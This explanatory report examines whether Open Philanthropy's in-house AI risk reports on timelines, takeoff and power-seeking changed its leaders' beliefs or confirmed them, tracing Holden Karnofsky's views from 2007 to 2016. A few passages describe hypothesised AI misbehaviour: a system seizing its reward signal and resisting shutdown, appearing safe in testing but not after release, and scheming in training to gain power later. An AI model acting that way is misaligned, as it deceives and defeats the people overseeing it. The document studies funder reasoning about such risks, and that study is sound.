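# Did commissioned AI risk reports change funders' beliefs or confirm what they already held?

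## The funder, the reports and what would count as a changed belief

Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is an American organisation that researches causes for wealthy donors and directs their grants. In 2015 it began funding work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and between 2020 and 2023 its researchers published long reports on when very powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and whether it might seek power over people. Such reports can change a funder's beliefs, strengthen them, or justify to outsiders grants that it would have made anyway. The difference matters because this funder was so large. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review of one of the reports, put its funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Nearly all the public evidence concerns this one organisation, so it is a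 poor guide to how other philanthropies treat the studies they pay for.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and the couple remained its main donors. In 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported more than $4 billion in giving since 2014; donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $100 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

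Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded GiveWell, also co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years before leaving in 2024. He set out its early public case on AI in 2016, four years before the first of the main reports, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. (Transformative AI means AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.)

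This report treats a funder's beliefs as those of the people who decide where its money goes, because the organisation itself may have no agreed view. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI because its staff often disagree. Yet when the researcher Ajeya Cotra released her draft report in 2020, she warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect the "institutional view", which suggests that she expected one to form. In the years of the early reports, the people who decided where Open Philanthropy's money went were chiefly Karnofsky, along with the senior grantmakers and the donors. A report could therefore change its author's mind without changing the funder's beliefs.

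### The reports and their authors

Three salaried researchers wrote the main reports: Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson.

- September 2020, the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks.
- September 2020, timelines. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, forecast when developers could afford the computing power to train transformative AI.
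- April 2021, power-seeking. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability.
- January 2023, takeoff speeds. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, asked how quickly AI might improve as it approaches and passes human level.
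- November 2023, scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later.

Davidson also published two reports in 2021, one on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth and one on what the history of other technologies implies about AI's arrival. Most of this work came from a team called Worldview Investigations. Carlsmith, who joined in early 2019 and later led the team, remembers the hypotheses it was meant to examine being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

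"Commissioned" here mostly means that Open Philanthropy had its own employees write the reports as part of their jobs, rather than hiring outsiders to deliver a verdict. Astral Codex Ten says the funder "asked" Cotra for a timelines report, and Davidson introduces his report as part of his work for Open Philanthropy.

The list gives publication dates, and publication came late in the process. Cotra writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on her draft mainly from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it only after an internal review. Karnofsky was among the colleagues who commented on Carlsmith's summary of the brain report before it appeared. Leaders could learn of a finding months before the public did, so a fair comparison of their views before and after has to start before the work began. Cotra's working period also began three months after the release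 of the language model GPT-2 and ended a month after the release of GPT-3, its much more capable successor, so anyone whose view of AI shifted in that time may have been reacting to the models.

The reports also build on one another. The brain study began with arguments from Dario Amodei, then one of the funder's technical advisers, although Carlsmith stresses that the conclusions are his own. Cotra drew on that study for her forecast, and Davidson modelled his framework on hers. A mistaken assumption in the early work could carry over into the later work, so agreement among the three authors is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working independently.

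### Credence, prior and update

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A prior is their credence before seeing a piece of evidence, and an update is the change the evidence causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the standard rule for updating is to drop every possibility the evidence excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they again sum to 100%.

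Suppose a funder puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% and orders a study that will conclude either "soon" or "not soon". The study has a 60% chance of concluding "soon" if the technology will arrive by 2036, and a 20% chance if it won't. In 100 such cases, the technology would arrive by 2036 in 10, and the study would conclude "soon" in 6 of those. It would also conclude "soon" in 18 of the other 90. The technology therefore arrives in 6 of the 24 cases with a "soon" verdict, so that verdict should raise the funder's estimate to 25%. It arrives in 4 of the 76 cases with a "not soon" verdict, which should lower the estimate to about 5%.

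The less expected verdict changes the estimate more, by 15 percentage points against roughly 5. Weighted by how likely each is, the two possible results, 25% and 5%, average exactly 10%, the starting estimate. A funder that is certain a report will raise its estimate has no reason to wait for the report before raising it.

The reports on AI contain few new observations. Their authors mostly work out what known facts and existing arguments imply, so the "evidence" is what they conclude by reasoning carefully. The same arithmetic applies to this evidence, provided the answer was still open when the work began.

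### How confidence can rise at a constant 10%

A funder may hold a credence of 10% firmly or loosely. Suppose it has not thought the matter through, and sees three answers that a careful inquiry might support: 2%, 10% and 18%. It gives the middle answer a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. Its overall credence is the weighted average:

(0.25 × 2%) + (0.50 × 10%) + (0.25 × 18%) = 10%

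A report then comes out at about 10%. Say that this result was nine times as likely if 10% is where careful inquiry leads as it was if either of the other answers is. The weights become 5%, 90% and 5%:

(0.05 × 2%) + (0.90 × 10%) + (0.05 × 18%) = 10%

The average has not moved, but the funder has learned a good deal. Suppose it would close its AI programme if it came to believe the chance was under 5%. The probability that more thought would bring it to that belief used to be one in four and is now one in twenty. It can therefore reasonably hire specialists and sign multi-year grants that would have been rash before.

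The same applies to forecasts of dates. According to a forum discussion, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the combined average of bell-shaped forecasts weights each one by its precision (the inverse of its variance). If two equally wide forecasts centred on 2050 rest on separate evidence, the combined forecast is still centred on 2050 but is about 30% narrower.

These figures depend on the nine-to-one ratio, which measures how easily the report could have reached a different result. Suppose the author leaned towards the employer's known opinion, so that a result near 10% was only twice as likely when 10% was the right answer as when it wasn't. The middle answer's weight would then rise from 50% to 67% instead of 90%. If the author would have arrived at 10% whatever the arguments showed, the ratio is one to one and the weights should not change. Employees knew what their leaders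 had published, so bias is a real worry in their reports, though this knowledge doesn't prove it.

### Four effects and the traces they would leave

A report can move the funder's estimate, narrow the uncertainty around an unchanged estimate, change a decision, or justify to other people a decision already made. Doing only the last of these is ratification.

Scholars who study how governments use research have drawn similar distinctions. Carol Weiss published the classic paper in 1979, and later writers built typologies on her work. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes *instrumental* use, in which officials apply a finding directly to a decision, and *conceptual* use, in which research changes how they think about a problem. Other scholars added *symbolic* use, in which officials gather research only to persuade others of a position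 they have already settled on, or to delay. A changed decision is instrumental use, and a moved or narrowed estimate is conceptual use. Ratification is closest to symbolic use, although a funder can ratify in good faith.

Weiss doubted that commissioned studies often settle decisions. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she called that expectation "wildly optimistic" and listed conditions that would have to coincide, including a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them in time. Open Philanthropy met some of these conditions better than a government department does, because few people had to agree and the researchers worked alongside them. But it had made the basic decision to fund AI safety five years before the first of the main reports appeared, and the findings were not clear-cut.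 Ajeya Cotra described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux", and Carlsmith called his 5% estimate of catastrophe "highly-unstable". On Weiss's reasoning, a report was more likely to affect how the funder thought about AI than whether it funded AI work.

Each effect predicts something different about what the funder's people said and did.

| Effect | Dated statements | Grants | Response to contrary evidence |
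|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate | The same person gives a different number before and after the work, in the direction of the report's findings | Spending shifts the same way, after a delay | A good counter-argument shifts the number again |
| Narrows the uncertainty | The central number stays; the range shrinks or the wording gets firmer | Larger or longer commitments to the same aims | Small shifts, with specific reasons drawn from the report |
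| Changes a decision | Numbers may stay the same | A new programme or priority appears, and staff cite the report for it | Staff reopen the decision if the finding fails |
| Justifies a decision to others | Number and confidence stay the same; staff cite the report to outsiders | Grants begin before the report and continue on course | Staff rebut the challenge or pass over it, and change nothing |

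These predictions overlap, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Grants don't reliably show whether a funder's risk estimate has changed. If 10% was already enough to justify a large AI programme, a rise to 25% might not alter any grants, while a wealthier donor or better applicants could double the spending with no change of belief. Openness to critics can also be mistaken for a change of belief. Open Philanthropy once gave the top prize in its essay contest to a paper that, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, strongly challenged its thinking. The prize is good evidence that the funder wanted to hear objections, but to show a changed belief, an estimate or a plan would also have to change.

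The hardest distinction to draw is between narrowed uncertainty and ratification. In both cases the leaders quote the same figure as before and keep making the same grants, now with a long report to cite. Their memories may not settle which happened, since the National Research Council doubts that even the users of research can sharply separate the ways they use it. It also quotes a political scientist's judgement that officials more often use research to reinforce an opinion than to form a new one. That judgement is about government officials, and a foundation with one main pair of donors may differ, but it is a reason not to assume that the reports persuaded anyone. The most useful evidence would be a document written before a report was finished, in which someone with a say over the money stated what result would make the AI programme smaller.

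## What the funder's leaders believed before the reports

In May 2016, three years before Cotra began work on her forecast, Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that without his 10% estimate for transformative AI, the cause would "probably still be a focus area" but would not rank as high. A report that lowered the estimate could therefore have made the AI programme less of a priority, but probably would not have ended it.

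In September 2016 he added a long account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, of how his opinions had changed since 2007. By then he was an advocate explaining his own change of mind, so his posts from those years are a useful check on his memory.

### Doubts about the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He heard it from people who later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a small charity since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute worked on value alignment, the problem of making sure that a very powerful AI pursues aims compatible with human values.

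He took the subject seriously from early on. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it was a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the Institute was a good place to donate, but said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

Two years later, Karnofsky published his fullest criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), on LessWrong, a forum popular with the Institute's supporters. He made three objections to the Institute's argument.

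- Even an AI with carefully designed "Friendly" goals would be extremely dangerous. Suppose the designers had a formal argument that their system was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they let an all-powerful system loose on the world, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.
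- The Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action best serves its goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation and shows a person the result, as Google Maps ranks routes and leaves the choice to the driver. Nearly all software already worked as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do so too.
- The Institute's scenario required several specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

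He also doubted the Institute's competence and rejected the argument that even an extremely small chance of success would justify a donation. But he called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a "relatively high-potential cause", which GiveWell planned to investigate.

He was at least as pessimistic as the Institute about whether a superhuman agent would be dangerous. His optimism depended on people building tools instead, so evidence that they would build agents would remove much of his reason for scepticism.

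### What changed his mind by early 2015

Karnofsky later said the most important change was in how he explained the lack of support from experts. In 2012, by his account, he assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that they were silent because they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. The tool–agent distinction was his best guess at those counterarguments. His 2012 essay only partly supports this account, since he listed the missing endorsements mainly as counting against the Institute. But by 2014 he was publicly asking why the experts were silent.

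He had moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no definite reasons to dismiss AI risk, but either took no interest in it or feared looking unserious. In January 2014 GiveWell began a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserves more work. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the current online version of the resulting report, lists interviews that spring with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich.

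The leaders did not yet agree. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger, later the funder's chief executive, ranked AI third among the risks GiveWell might work on, behind biosecurity and geoengineering, and expected it to receive less money than either. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous agents. But he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers to support their lack of concern, and he thought one might be worth funding even if it concluded that the majority was right.

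In a note added to Berger's post, Karnofsky said he found the cause more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He wanted to know whether the lack of work on AI risk came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from neglect. He guessed that it was neglect, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could lead to human extinction. Karnofsky calls the reaction to it his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release, and it seemed to him a clearer version of what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew wide and favourable attention, and Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky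 found the published criticisms weak and saw no researcher use his tool–agent argument. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

This was good evidence on the question he had been asking, because a prominent book should have drawn out any strong rebuttal that researchers had long known. What he learned about the researchers removed a reason for thinking the argument must be wrong, but he hadn't learned how hard alignment would be or how likely a catastrophe was. His note of June 2014 shows that he was already leaning this way before the book came out, although he remembers the reaction as a great surprise.

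GiveWell had paused its investigation to wait for a conference on AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held the conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, and Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for GiveWell. In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update", citing an open letter from a wide range of experts and Elon Musk's $10 million commitment to fund research. Karnofsky later acknowledged that the letter was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. The conference confirmed for him that the strong counterarguments he had expected did not exist.

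Progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, undermined Karnofsky's tool–agent objection. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Both methods also produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had imagined a tool that would show its reasoning to its user. Of the reasons he gives, this one bears most directly on whether AI would be dangerous.

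He also came to trust people whose judgement he had once discounted. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, particularly impressed him. He found that staff there and at MIRI gave positive arguments for chances such as 1% or 10%, rather than resting their case on tiny probabilities. By 2016, Nick Beckstead, who had also worked at the institute, was his colleague and housemate. Karnofsky thinks his changing social circle influenced him relatively little, though this is difficult for anyone to judge in their own case.

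By early 2015, he felt that the value alignment problem was "a real risk". He had also concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts. This made him less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, and more likely to give weight to arguments that were getting attention from the right people in effective altruism. So when the long reports arrived a few years later, indifference from outside academics would have mattered less to him than it had in 2012.

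### The cause report of August 2015

GiveWell published the results of its investigation as *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Five months earlier, in March, it had already described AI as "highly important and worthy of investment," though it still ranked biosecurity first and wasn't sure how much room Musk's money left for other donors. The interviews and reading helped form that opinion, which the finished report recorded and defended.

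GiveWell called the risks "plausible" but many aspects of them "highly uncertain", and gave no overall probability of catastrophe. It listed several reasons for doubt. Nobody knew when AI might match people at most jobs. Narrower systems might change the world first, and so change the nature of the risks. AI tools might arrive before AI agents, as Karnofsky had argued. A system with a badly chosen goal might tamper with its own reward signal and never threaten anyone. The move from subhuman to superhuman ability might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

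GiveWell reasoned that with stakes this large, a plausible risk was worth preparing for even under extreme uncertainty. A funder that reasons this way needs to know only that the probability of catastrophe isn't negligible, not whether it is 2% or 20%. Staff looked for people who could argue well against preparing, and found the arguments "largely unconvincing". They also referred readers to Luke Muehlhauser's collected replies to critics. Muehlhauser had run the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012 and was now a GiveWell research analyst, though he had written the replies outside that job.

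GiveWell's reading of the open letter shows how hard it had become for experts to lower its concern. Staff were unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. GiveWell took such support as a reason to worry more, but it also saw reason for concern if the signatories didn't mean to support that research, because signing without comment suggested that well-placed people were not thinking about the problem.

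Evidence should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it, so this reasoning is sound only if some third result would have lowered GiveWell's estimate, such as signatories explaining publicly why loss of control was not a problem. GiveWell noted that it had seen no such statements. A sceptic could still have changed GiveWell's view with a good argument, but not by merely finding the subject uninteresting.

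Staff were also unsure whether faster AI progress would be bad. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student they consulted in 2015, was highly uncertain about its overall effect on existential risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). In an early staff model, *Differential technological development*, the effect on the risk of human extinction was "very unclear".

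However, Karnofsky says that during 2015 he "significantly changed" his mind about when transformative AI might arrive, as the organisation co-funded a first round of research grants and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. This was four years before Cotra started her report.

### The probabilities of May 2016

On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would produce one of 1% or more.

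Both figures are minimums, so a later report with a much higher estimate, such as 40%, need not have contradicted him. But he also thought there was some chance that thorough work would produce a figure below 10%.

Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys or trends. In the survey he considered most useful, AI researchers gave the year by which they thought there was a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most had answered without much thought, and that people who took part in such surveys were unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also thought computers' processing power was little help in predicting when AI would match people's abilities, even though it might soon match the brain's or might already have done so.

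He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) They and three other early-career researchers were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list did not seem especially long. No problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error, and improved versions of deep learning might solve several. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

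Karnofsky himself warned that the three advisers were close friends of his, relatively junior, and not a representative sample of researchers, so there were "risks in leaning too heavily on their thinking". His view also rested on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect it to convince outsiders. Carlsmith's later brain study started from Amodei's arguments, so it was not a fully independent check on the 2016 estimate.

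The companion post, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among its reservations. To guard against this, staff had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 had agreed. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. However, a few prominent researchers who they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so staff may not have heard some of the strongest objections. Most of the researchers who did talk had spent little time on the subject.

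Karnofsky also said his estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, the advisers had given lower figures, surveys had pointed to much later dates, or there had been clear signs that computers were decades from matching the brain. He thought the estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10% without a great deal of new information or investigation, which would take at least six to twelve months. Cotra later spent more than a year on her forecast, so by Karnofsky's own standard it was a large enough inquiry that it could have changed his mind.

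Karnofsky was much less definite about whether such an AI would turn against human interests. He distinguished misuse, in which terrorists or authoritarian rulers exploit a powerful AI, from accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers specified badly. In one of his examples, a system trained to earn a reward might learn to seize control of its reward signal and resist being shut down. It might do so only after release, having looked safe in testing.

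His "rough impression" was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", assuming people took the precautions he expected. He thought it might still be likely enough to matter, given the stakes, but he gave no number. He had encountered very large differences of opinion on the question and could imagine his own view changing a lot within about a year.

### How strong were the priors?

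Strong priors would have been hard for any report to change. A prior can be strong because it assigns a high probability to a claim, or because it would take a lot of evidence to shift. By 2016, Karnofsky's beliefs about AI differed both in how probable he thought they were and in how much evidence it would have taken to change them.

His belief that AI deserved priority was firm because it didn't depend on any single estimate. AI would have stayed a focus area even without the 10% figure, and misuse was a reason to work on it even if accidents proved easy to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and would cause a catastrophic accident in 5% of the cases where it arrives. The risk is then 0.5% over 20 years, or about 1.25% over 50 years at the same rate. If accidents follow in 20% of cases, the 50-year risk is about 5%. Both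 50-year figures are above 1%, and Berger had described a risk of 1% or more over 50 to 100 years as reasonably high. A report could therefore have moved the accident estimate from 5% to 20%, or from 20% to 5%, without changing the case for working on AI.

Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" about the priority. In the first year he committed senior staff time more than money, and he planned a formal review after about twelve months. His biggest reservation had long been that useful work might not be possible so early, since the technology might well be more than 100 years away.

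The 2016 posts do not show that he held strong prior beliefs about misaligned AI. He said publicly that the probability was "not high" and that his estimate might change. A careful study of that risk could therefore have changed his view more than a study of whether AI was worth funding at all. Because he gave no number, nobody can say by how many percentage points a report later moved his estimate. His belief about timing was firmer than his belief about misalignment, but less firm than his belief that AI was worth funding. He gave a minimum estimate, had moderate confidence in it, and listed findings that would have lowered it.

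Karnofsky's earlier change of mind about AI also suggests that he could be persuaded. *Three key issues I've changed my mind about* (2016) describes his shift from sceptic to advocate of AI work, and he had published his scepticism at length only four years earlier. But the main causes were the reactions of AI researchers, developments in the technology and people he had come to trust, and the shift happened before the funder produced any of its long reports.

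### What the donors believed

Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give weight to Karnofsky's beliefs. In the same summary, he called his own change of mind "a major factor" in the organisation's decision to take up AI. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of the money, but far less is on record about what they thought.

In her first major interview, with the *Washington Post* in December 2014, Tuna said she came to philanthropy "without a really fixed worldview" and with "a blank slate" (Cha, 2014, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*). She was one of four people investigating causes full-time while Moskovitz ran his software company, Asana, so she was not simply receiving Karnofsky's advice. The article lists AI among possible catastrophes, alongside supervolcanoes and antibiotic resistance, and describes biosecurity as perhaps the ripest for investment. This suggests that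 she had no strong early commitment to AI, although her remark about a blank slate concerned her approach to giving in general.

The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, did put its name to some of the early statements. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), the original version of Berger's post, has an introductory note saying that "we" means GiveWell and Good Ventures. The foundation also listed the post on its blog, where it often republished GiveWell's writing to explain the reasoning behind its work. Good Ventures was publicly associated with a list that placed AI third, but this does not show whether Tuna agreed with Berger's caution or Karnofsky's enthusiasm.

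Later sources are no more direct about what Moskovitz and Tuna believed. In September 2016 the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy* published *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, but the concerned funder it named was the Open Philanthropy Project, "anchored by the wealth of" the couple. AI safety had become one of Moskovitz's main interests by the time Stratechery interviewed him in October 2025, but that is little evidence of what he believed nine years earlier. Neither he nor Tuna appears to have published a probability for transformative AI or for an AI catastrophe before the reports came out. They may have shared Karnofsky's view of the risk in 2016, or they may have trusted his judgement without holding a firm view themselves.

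## Why the reports were commissioned and who wrote them

At the start of 2019, the funder's case on AI still rested largely on the conversations with friends and advisers that Karnofsky had described in 2016. Karnofsky announced a new team, Worldview Investigations, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. The team would identify "debatable views we hold that play a key role in our cause prioritization" (the choice of which problems to fund, and how much), study the arguments for and against them, and produce material that helped outsiders understand and criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036.

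He had not decided what form the material should take. His best guess was staff reports that explained their reasoning in full, but he also mentioned reports by contractors or grantees and recorded conversations. He wanted the team to make the funder's views more precise and expose its key beliefs to as much criticism as possible. He wrote that it would be "a major benefit" if either the staff or people who disagreed with them changed their minds.

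The team therefore had to test the funder's beliefs and also persuade other people of them from the beginning. These two jobs are compatible, since a belief that survives a real test deserves to persuade people. But a funder can easily say that it would welcome being wrong. Karnofsky would have made a stronger commitment by naming a result that would lead the funder to shrink its AI programme, and he named none in his annual reviews for 2018, 2019 or 2020.

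### The decision that was waiting

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published an update on how it might divide its capital between "worldviews", which, according to *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization worldview*, it defined as highly debatable sets of beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A "long-termist" judges a grant by how much it improves civilization's prospects over the very long run, while a "near-termist" looks for good results that people can verify within their lifetimes, such as lives saved from malaria. In a passage of the update that Giving Compass reposted, Open Philanthropy called the division of money between causes "arguably the most important choice we are making as a philanthropist".

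In 2018 the funder chose to hold more money in reserve, rather than expand its budgets, until it was more confident about its priorities. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky repeated that more than half of available capital was "reasonably likely" to go to long-term giving. He called the team's work "crucial" for dividing capital between long-term and near-term giving, and for ranking the long-term causes. It mattered less for choosing among near-term causes, which Berger was investigating with a separate team.

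Karnofsky did not spell out how a forecast about AI would affect the division, but the reasoning can be inferred. Donors can do little for people centuries from now unless they can influence an imminent event that will shape those people's lives. Transformative AI within 20 years would be such an event. A high probability of it would favour long-term giving, and AI in particular, while a very low one would make biosecurity look better by comparison. The funder could also act on either answer. In a 2016 essay, Coefficient Giving said it kept staff in many causes partly so that it could adjust if its best guess changed.

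The reserve is the best sign in the annual reviews that the findings might affect the funder's decisions, because a funder that wanted only a justification would not have needed to wait. But the funder delayed only growth in its total giving, and the AI programme kept making grants while the team worked. The programme's largest recommendation in the 2018 review was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Whether the programme's spending later followed the findings has to be checked in the grant records.

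### Timelines first, risk later

The team began with several questions about the risks of advanced AI. By the end of the first year it had dropped all but one, because the work was much slower than Karnofsky had expected. The questions drew on many fields and did not fit the methods of any one of them. An analyst had to learn several literatures without hope of becoming expert in them, spend a long time collecting comments from specialists, and keep deciding which parts of the question to study closely and which to cover briefly.

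The remaining question was whether there was "a strong case for reasonable likelihood" of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. This differs slightly from the original plan, which was to examine arguments on both sides. A team looking for a strong case can still report that it found none, but it will spend most of its effort building the case.

In the next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed the forecasting work that Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson had published. He also said for the first time that the team was turning to a more thorough assessment of "what sorts of risks transformative AI might pose" and what those risks meant for the funder's priorities. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking appeared in April 2021, six years after the AI grants began.

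This order is odd for a funder that wanted to learn as much as possible, because in 2016 Karnofsky was less sure about accidents with misaligned AI than about timing.

Karnofsky may well have had two reasons for starting with a report on timelines. If transformative AI was a century away, the question of whether it would seek power could wait, so it was reasonable to settle the timing first. The second, less flattering reason would be that he had not expected his 10% estimate to convince outsiders, and a long report would supply the defence it lacked.

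Whatever the reason, the delay did some harm. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, thought that the classic arguments about AI accidents had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and the many career changes they had motivated. He still wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had also been making grants for years, and it had specialist staff and organisations that depended on it. A finding that the risk was negligible would have been far more awkward then than in 2015, both for the funder and for the employee who had to deliver it.

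### A bednet report for AI

Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, recalls an early meeting about the team's purpose in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The staff wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust them or their advisers to be able to understand the funder's main beliefs about AI, and then either accept them or tell the staff where they had gone wrong.

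Their model was GiveWell's public analysis of charities that hand out bednets against malaria. People who cared a great deal about the subject could work through it in depth, while others could "spot-check" it by testing a few steps and using the result to decide how far to trust the rest.

Carlsmith was writing almost seven years later, in a warm farewell that he had shown to the funder's communications staff before publishing it. His account alone would call for caution, but Karnofsky wrote much the same in his 2018 review, before the team had produced anything, so the aim is probably not a product of hindsight.

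Carlsmith adds that the staff knew most of their potential readers would never read the reports closely enough to check them. They were betting that the chance to check would improve their own thinking and the wider debate even if few people took it. This is plausible, because an author who expects a hostile reader has to write down steps that a friendly colleague would let pass, and may find a flaw in the argument while doing so. But the mere existence of a long report can also lend authority to a weak conclusion, even if hardly anyone checks it.

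Whether the funder's leaders read the reports closely matters more for its own beliefs than whether the public did. At least some of those leaders were involved before publication. Carlsmith thanks Karnofsky and Berger for their input on earlier stages of the power-seeking project, and Nick Beckstead, who led the new team at its start, for guidance throughout.

The reports resemble GiveWell's more in how they are written than in the evidence behind them. Someone who doubts a bednet estimate can look up the price of a net and the trials that counted deaths with and without nets. Readers of Carlsmith's report can confirm that his six probabilities multiply to about 5%, but no trial exists to test whether any of the six is right. Karnofsky contrasted GiveWell's giving with Open Philanthropy's at an event in December 2017. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he describes an approach in which nine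 out of ten grants might fail completely, perhaps embarrassingly, and the tenth make up for them all.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and did not claim GiveWell's kind of precision. He gave numbers because a vague phrase such as "significant risk" is harder to disagree with productively. A distrustful reader could therefore find the exact premise they disagreed with, but had to use their own judgement to decide who was right.

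### An author who already took the argument seriously

Readers had to rely heavily on the writers' judgement, so it matters whom the funder hired. It advertised research posts publicly in February 2018 and had filled five by December, after a long series of trials. Carlsmith, a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford, did a three-month trial before joining full-time in early 2019.

Carlsmith had known about the argument for more than five years by then. He first heard it in 2013, at a picnic, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously. He worked at the institute in 2017 and 2018.

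In a June 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith remembers looking for people who could explain why the argument was obviously wrong. He asked an acquaintance in the field, who answered, more or less, that it might be right. Carlsmith had no decisive objection, and it seemed to him that nobody else did either.

Karnofsky had come around to the subject in much the same way, through Bostrom's book, an unsuccessful search for counterarguments, and people at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carlsmith, whose report treated the danger as real, had met many of the same arguments in the same circle, so his agreement should have moved Karnofsky less than the same conclusion from a researcher who had come to the subject another way.

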